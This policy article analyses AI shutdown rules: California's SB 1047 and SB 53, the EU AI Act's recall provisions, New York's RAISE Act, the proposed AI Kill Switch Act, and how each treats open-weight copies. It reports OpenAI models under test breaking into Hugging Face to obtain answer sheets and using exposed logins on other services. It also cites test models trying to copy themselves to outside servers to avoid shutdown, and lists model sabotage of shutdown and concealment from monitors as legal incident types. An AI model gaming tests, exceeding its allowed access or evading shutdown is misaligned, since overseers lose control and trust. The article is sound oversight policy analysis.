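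Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, when the July 3 text was current. She thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of harms AI was already causing. Like Meta, she also objected that it relied on safety standards that were not ready. Neither objection depends on who the bill would have required to be able to stop a downloaded copy.

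The final text gives the concern about open release considerable support. The duties to protect a model against theft and to be able to shut it down covered only derivatives the developer controlled. But the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm covered derivatives in general, including those that strangers had made from published weights. A developer also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

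The committee itself had doubts about how far developers could meet this responsibility. Under its proposal, the original developer remained responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly a third of the minimum used to train a covered model. Yet much less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that it saw changes after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for the training of GPT-4:

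13 trillion ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

So someone other than the developer might noticeably alter a model with a tiny fraction of the original training. The committee considered whether a developer could guarantee safety against every alteration below the threshold and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

Supporters answered that the bill didn't ask for a guarantee. The final text required "reasonable care," and the sponsors' summary noted that developers already owe that under ordinary negligence law. The bill also excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere. According to the summary, judges would often ask whether an attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's help. The Future of Life Institute also said that developers would not be responsible for harms unrelated to their own creation, use or release of a model.

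That is a good answer to the claim that any misuse would ruin a developer. It is less reassuring about open release, because releasing the weights was one of the acts for which a developer could be responsible. Developers would also have had to make the judgment knowing that they couldn't take the weights back if they were wrong. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised more testing before an open release than before a hosted one, and would sometimes have advised against open release. Whether that caution would have been good or bad depends on how dangerous the model was.

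### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. According to CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the governor's veto went back to the Senate on September 29, and the bill failed.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not give the shutdown duty as a reason for his veto.

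Afterward, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, Wiener's next bill on the subject.

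## Shutdown in the EU AI Act, later US state laws and the AI Kill Switch Act

The EU's AI Act was in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It requires a way to stop certain AI systems and lets authorities order a company to recall a product, though it doesn't use the term "full shutdown." In the United States, California and New York enacted AI safety laws in 2025 that left shutdown out, and in July 2026 two members of the House introduced a bill that would require it nationwide. These laws and bills differ considerably on who is supposed to stop a model, and none deals clearly with a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

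### A stop button for the person in charge

Many of the AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. Article 14 requires the company that supplies such a system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and the system must halt in a safe state.

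A nurse who presses the button shuts down only the hospital's system, and the developer of the underlying model may never hear about it. Open weights therefore don't prevent this kind of shutdown. If a company builds a hospital tool on a downloaded model, the button can end the inference program on the hospital's own machine. Bringing the system to a safe state may take more work, because a system that controls equipment can't always stop halfway through a task.

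The hospital may also have a duty to stop using the system. It is what the Act calls a deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its work. A deployer with reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty can halt copies that other people hold, as long as the holders are identifiable and obey the law.

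### What recalling a file could mean

The Act takes the terms withdrawal and recall from product-safety law, which legislators wrote for goods like toys and kettles. Withdrawal is meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is meant to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. National authorities can demand either measure for a dangerous high-risk system and set a deadline of at most 15 working days.

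Withdrawal makes sense for published weights because the developer can close its download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. Recall is harder to picture because someone who returns a file can keep a copy. The remaining options are to disable the system or take it out of service, but with weights released in the usual way, only the holder or someone who controls the holder's machine can do that.

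The Act's definition of a recall requires only that a measure aim to get the system back or out of use, so a public notice asking every deployer to stop might count even if some ignored it. The term "deployers" also excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes. Under this definition, a developer could probably recall an open-weight model while thousands of copies kept running. Özcan and colleagues write that such models "cannot be recalled" once developers release them, which is true in the everyday sense of the word.

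### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over these models from August 2, 2026. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but Article 93 still applies to them.

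The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI *systems*, but Article 93 applies the terms to *models*, which the Act treats as components of systems. A weights file is a model, so the definition of recall, read literally, doesn't cover it. The obvious solution is to apply the same definition anyway. A developer would then take down its own copies, ask hosting sites and commercial hosts to do the same, and warn deployers. If it did so promptly, the Commission would have trouble calling the developer's failure to stop the remaining copies negligent. The Commission might argue instead that publishing the weights was negligent.

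Neither the Act's preamble nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explains how a company would recall weights that others have downloaded. According to the preamble, developers should notify the Commission early about models likely to pose systemic risks, especially those they plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. Companies that sign the code, published by the Commission in July 2025, commit to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are unacceptable. Under the code, they may stop protecting a model's weights against theft once they have made them public.

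Under the Commission's guidelines from the same month, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if, as a rule of thumb, the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original model did. The Commission would have to send that person a separate request. Most derivatives take far less computing, and it is unclear who would have to recall them.

### What SB 53 dropped

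Wiener's second bill, SB 53, started out much milder than SB 1047 and mainly covered what developers had to publish and report. A July 2025 amendment would have required large developers to disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled.

A developer that couldn't shut down its models would have violated SB 1047, but it could have complied with the July version of SB 53 by disclosing that it couldn't. Like the final version of SB 1047, the July version limited shutdown to models under the developer's control, so developers wouldn't have had to report whether they could shut down downloaded copies. A company that published its weights could have truthfully said it was able to shut down its models because it could switch off its own servers.

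The law that Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 dropped even this. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, but shutdown isn't one of them. The closest is how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer may well mention shutdown there but doesn't have to. The framework must also cover protection of *unreleased* weights, so that duty, too, ends when a company publishes them.

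In July, SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report an incident, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. By September, the bill included a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats, according to a later Assembly analysis. The state would therefore find out quickly that a model was dangerous, but the bill gave it no power to order the model offline.

*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Most open-weight models are in at least one of these groups.

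New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no shutdown duty either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a judgment they would make before release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The signed version relies on published safety plans and on incident reports due within 72 hours.

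### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, and Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and they attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an opinion article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services.

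Since this was an internal test, the models were presumably running on OpenAI's own servers throughout. If so, OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but during those four days it didn't know it needed to, and a shutdown capability would not have fixed that.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the break-in and the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and says the bill addresses the problems behind both. But the bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before the disclosure. The bill may have been largely finished before its sponsors knew about the break-in, which would explain why it fits that incident rather badly.

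### Four things a company would have to be able to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to write a rule requiring each "covered entity" to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference of its covered technology
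- terminate users' access to it
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shut the technology down

The bill doesn't explain what shutting a model down involves beyond stopping inference. It might mean taking the model off the servers or cutting the servers' power. The third capability is broader than the bill's name suggests, because the risk can be merely that someone will break the law or the product's terms of service.

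Lieu and Moran's press release also lists throttling among the required abilities, but the bill includes it in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must only consider requiring. Other measures on the list include disabling a single capability and moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The list closely resembles the steps that O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed in 2023, and the bill calls it a "deployment-corrections framework," after their term.

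The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure and publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. The standards would be due 180 days after enactment, 90 days later than the binding rule, so companies might have to start designing their shutdown systems before the standards are published.

### Who would have to comply

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a covered entity only if it meets all three of these conditions:

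- It operates a covered system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

An entity is exempt if it operates the technology, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

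None of the three conditions depends on who developed the model, although the press release describes the requirements as a duty on developers. A cloud company that downloaded Kimi K3 and earned $600 million from hosting it would be covered if K3 cost enough to develop, but a laboratory that published a model and never hosted it would not.

The revenue condition could also delay coverage. If "technology" means a particular model, a company isn't covered in the year it launches that model, because the model earned nothing the year before. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so on this reading the bill wouldn't have applied to that model until 2027 at the earliest, and by then a newer one might have replaced it. There is no such delay if "technology" means the whole family of Claude models, which the definition of an AI system is loose enough to allow. The Secretary could also settle the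 term's meaning by rule.

### Does it affect open-weight models?

On August 6, Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he did not rule out including them in an "alert system" later. He called open-weight models "a difficult problem" because people take the released files and change them however they want, so the government can't work with the company to fix them. His office reposted the interview as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

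The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. It mentions the release of weights only in its rulemaking provisions. The Secretary of Homeland Security must update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days and then every year, and one of the factors to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available." The Secretary could use this factor to include open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them, or to exclude them, since a duty to withdraw them would be pointless. The department could therefore change whether the bill covers these models without another vote in Congress.

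Applying the definitions to different companies gives these results, assuming that each model cost enough to develop:

| Company | Covered? | Copies it would have to be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts its own closed model and earned $600 million from it | Yes | Those on its servers and probably its partners' |
| Publishes weights and offers no hosted service | Probably not | None |
| Hosts another developer's open-weight model and earned $600 million from it | Yes | Those on its servers |
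| Hosts the same model and earned $100 million from it | No | None |
| Hosts its own model, earned $600 million from it, and also publishes the weights | Yes | Those on its servers, and arguably everyone's |

The second row includes "probably" because someone could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism" for making a model available. The comparison is weak, since the company still runs the model when it offers a programming interface or a hosted service.

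The last row is the hard case. Moonshot, which both hosts K3 and publishes its weights, would fall in this row if its revenue and costs were high enough. Such a company must be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity." The bill defines covered technology by its development cost, regardless of who runs it. A copy on a student's computer is the same file as the copy in the company's data center, so its development cost is the same. Read literally, the bill might therefore require the company to be able to stop both.

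SB 1047 had a similar problem in April 2024, and California's legislators eventually solved it by limiting the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer." The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit.

The narrower reading is still more natural. "Of such covered entity" can mean the technology that the company operates, since operating it is the first condition for being covered. A court would also hesitate to decide that Congress had required the impossible without clearly saying so. Lieu evidently intends the narrow reading, though judges give little weight to what a sponsor says on television. Adding "controlled" would remove the doubt. Without it, a large company's lawyers might reasonably advise against publishing the weights of a model that the company also sells.

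Lieu's statement is therefore right about the typical downloaded copy, but too broad as a description of the bill, which would affect open-weight models run by very large hosts. The bill would not cover smaller hosts, even if they were collectively important. For example, if six unrelated companies each earned $400 million from hosting K3, their combined revenue would be $2.4 billion, but the bill would cover none of them.

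### Emergency orders

Once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. There are four types of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
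- concealment, by the model, of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second of the four types requires harm, but each counts only if it has already happened, and outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." Danger alone therefore isn't enough for an order. This makes the bill narrower than described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which said the power applies to models the government considers too dangerous.

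Neither incident in the press release seems likely to qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI wasn't offering to anyone. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models got out. It could also base its case on GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the unreleased model. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI would surely argue that the phrase covers an internal evaluation.

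The June case fits even less well, because the worry was that people might misuse Fable 5, not that the model was pursuing its own goals.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how it had been running. SB 1047's June 2024 text allowed a judge to order deletion, while this bill treats the weights as evidence. Preserving them also lets the company restart the model if the order turns out to be a mistake. The company would have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable," and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. A company that had published its weights could at least post a warning for people with downloaded copies, which may be close to what Lieu meant by an alert system.

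The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is practical for a company's own data centers, but no inspector could verify compliance with an order that covered every copy of a published model. This is another reason to think the bill's drafters had hosted models in mind.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the Secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress. Anthropic had much less basis for a challenge in June, when the Commerce Department's letter didn't give a reason.

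Penalties for violating the act would be up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue condition would earn

$500 million ÷ 365 ≈ $1.4 million

a day from the model, so defying an order could cost it almost 15 times what the model brought in. For a company with 100 times the revenue, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. It might pay that for a while if it thought the order was wrong. The bill also forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

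### What supporters and critics think the switch is

Most of the supporters quoted in the press release have hosted models in mind. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes on a car and expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to win more customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants a guarantee that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Both describe a company stopping a system it runs itself, and the bill would largely ensure that companies can do this.

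Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute notes that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. Semafor gave this as a reason the bill could be hard to implement. If a model succeeded, its developer would be in much the same position as a developer whose weights had been stolen or published, with a copy running on a machine the developer doesn't control. The bill would let the government punish a company for failing to stop that copy, but wouldn't give anyone a new way to stop it.

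The press release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll doesn't show which copies of a model those voters expected this capability to stop, and few of them are likely to have thought about downloaded weights.

Some opponents of shutdown requirements assume that the switch must be built into the model. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes the AI Kill Switch Act as forcing companies to "embed" a kill switch in their AI systems. Fei-Fei Li made a similar assumption about SB 1047. The Act requires a shutdown capability but doesn't specify where it must be located, so a company could comply by blocking requests at its servers without altering the model. The article also describes a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords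 on its own servers and locks out its operators. That concern applies to hosted models, and it's a good reason to keep a way of cutting the power that doesn't depend on those passwords.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Kate Klonick (2026) argued that the story behind the bill, of an AI going rogue, was self-serving hype that was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Her objection doesn't depend on what shutdown means. The details of the break-in give it some support if OpenAI could have stopped its models but hadn't noticed what they were doing.

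After the June suspension, Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) called for intermediate options. He, too, was thinking of hosted models, for which such options exist. The bill's graduated measures might satisfy him if the Secretary required them.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does fairly well on the first and third questions, since it names the official who gives the order and lists the incidents that permit one, though the list has odd gaps. It does worst on what the switch would shut off.

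In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2026) describe technical switches at many levels, from a single chip or network address to an entire data center. Each level has an "intervention owner," who has technical control of the switch and may not be the model's developer. Before giving an order, officials would have to work out where the incident is coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them. The researchers expect that officials might need several broad measures at once if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

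Companies also sell "kill switches" that do not shut down a model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need. A business could use such a tool on an agent built from downloaded weights, because it controls what the agent can log in to. But the weights would still run, and the tool would not affect anyone outside that business.

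### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

At the end of November the AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended and told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session." If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, he will have to introduce it again. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean among recent proposals to require AI kill switches.

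Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown, but the audit provision might bar a state from requiring auditors to check a developer's shutdown system. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of the sponsors published an outline on November 19 that would keep state laws offering stronger protection, though no new bill text had followed.

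California is planning that kind of audit. On September 18, Newsom signed an executive order that asked a group of experts for ways to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organization continually verifying that it works. They had two months, according to the announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

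The recommendations came out on November 18. They would require companies to develop verified protocols "to shut down their models if needed" and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The final SB 1047 had let developers decide when to shut a model down, unless a court intervened. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026), a CalMatters report carried by Lost Coast Outpost, explained that the state would use its power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The experts also recommended cutting the usual deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

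These are recommendations, and California's legislators can't introduce bills based on them until December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law."

One recommendation is to require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. Drafters would have to decide whether this applies only to copies on the developer's own servers or also to every downloaded copy. A company can demonstrate shutdown on its own servers in an afternoon, even for a model whose weights it has published, so the narrower requirement would let open release continue much as it does now. No company could demonstrate shutdown of every downloaded copy, so the broader requirement would in effect ban open release of the models the law covers, even if no one intended that.
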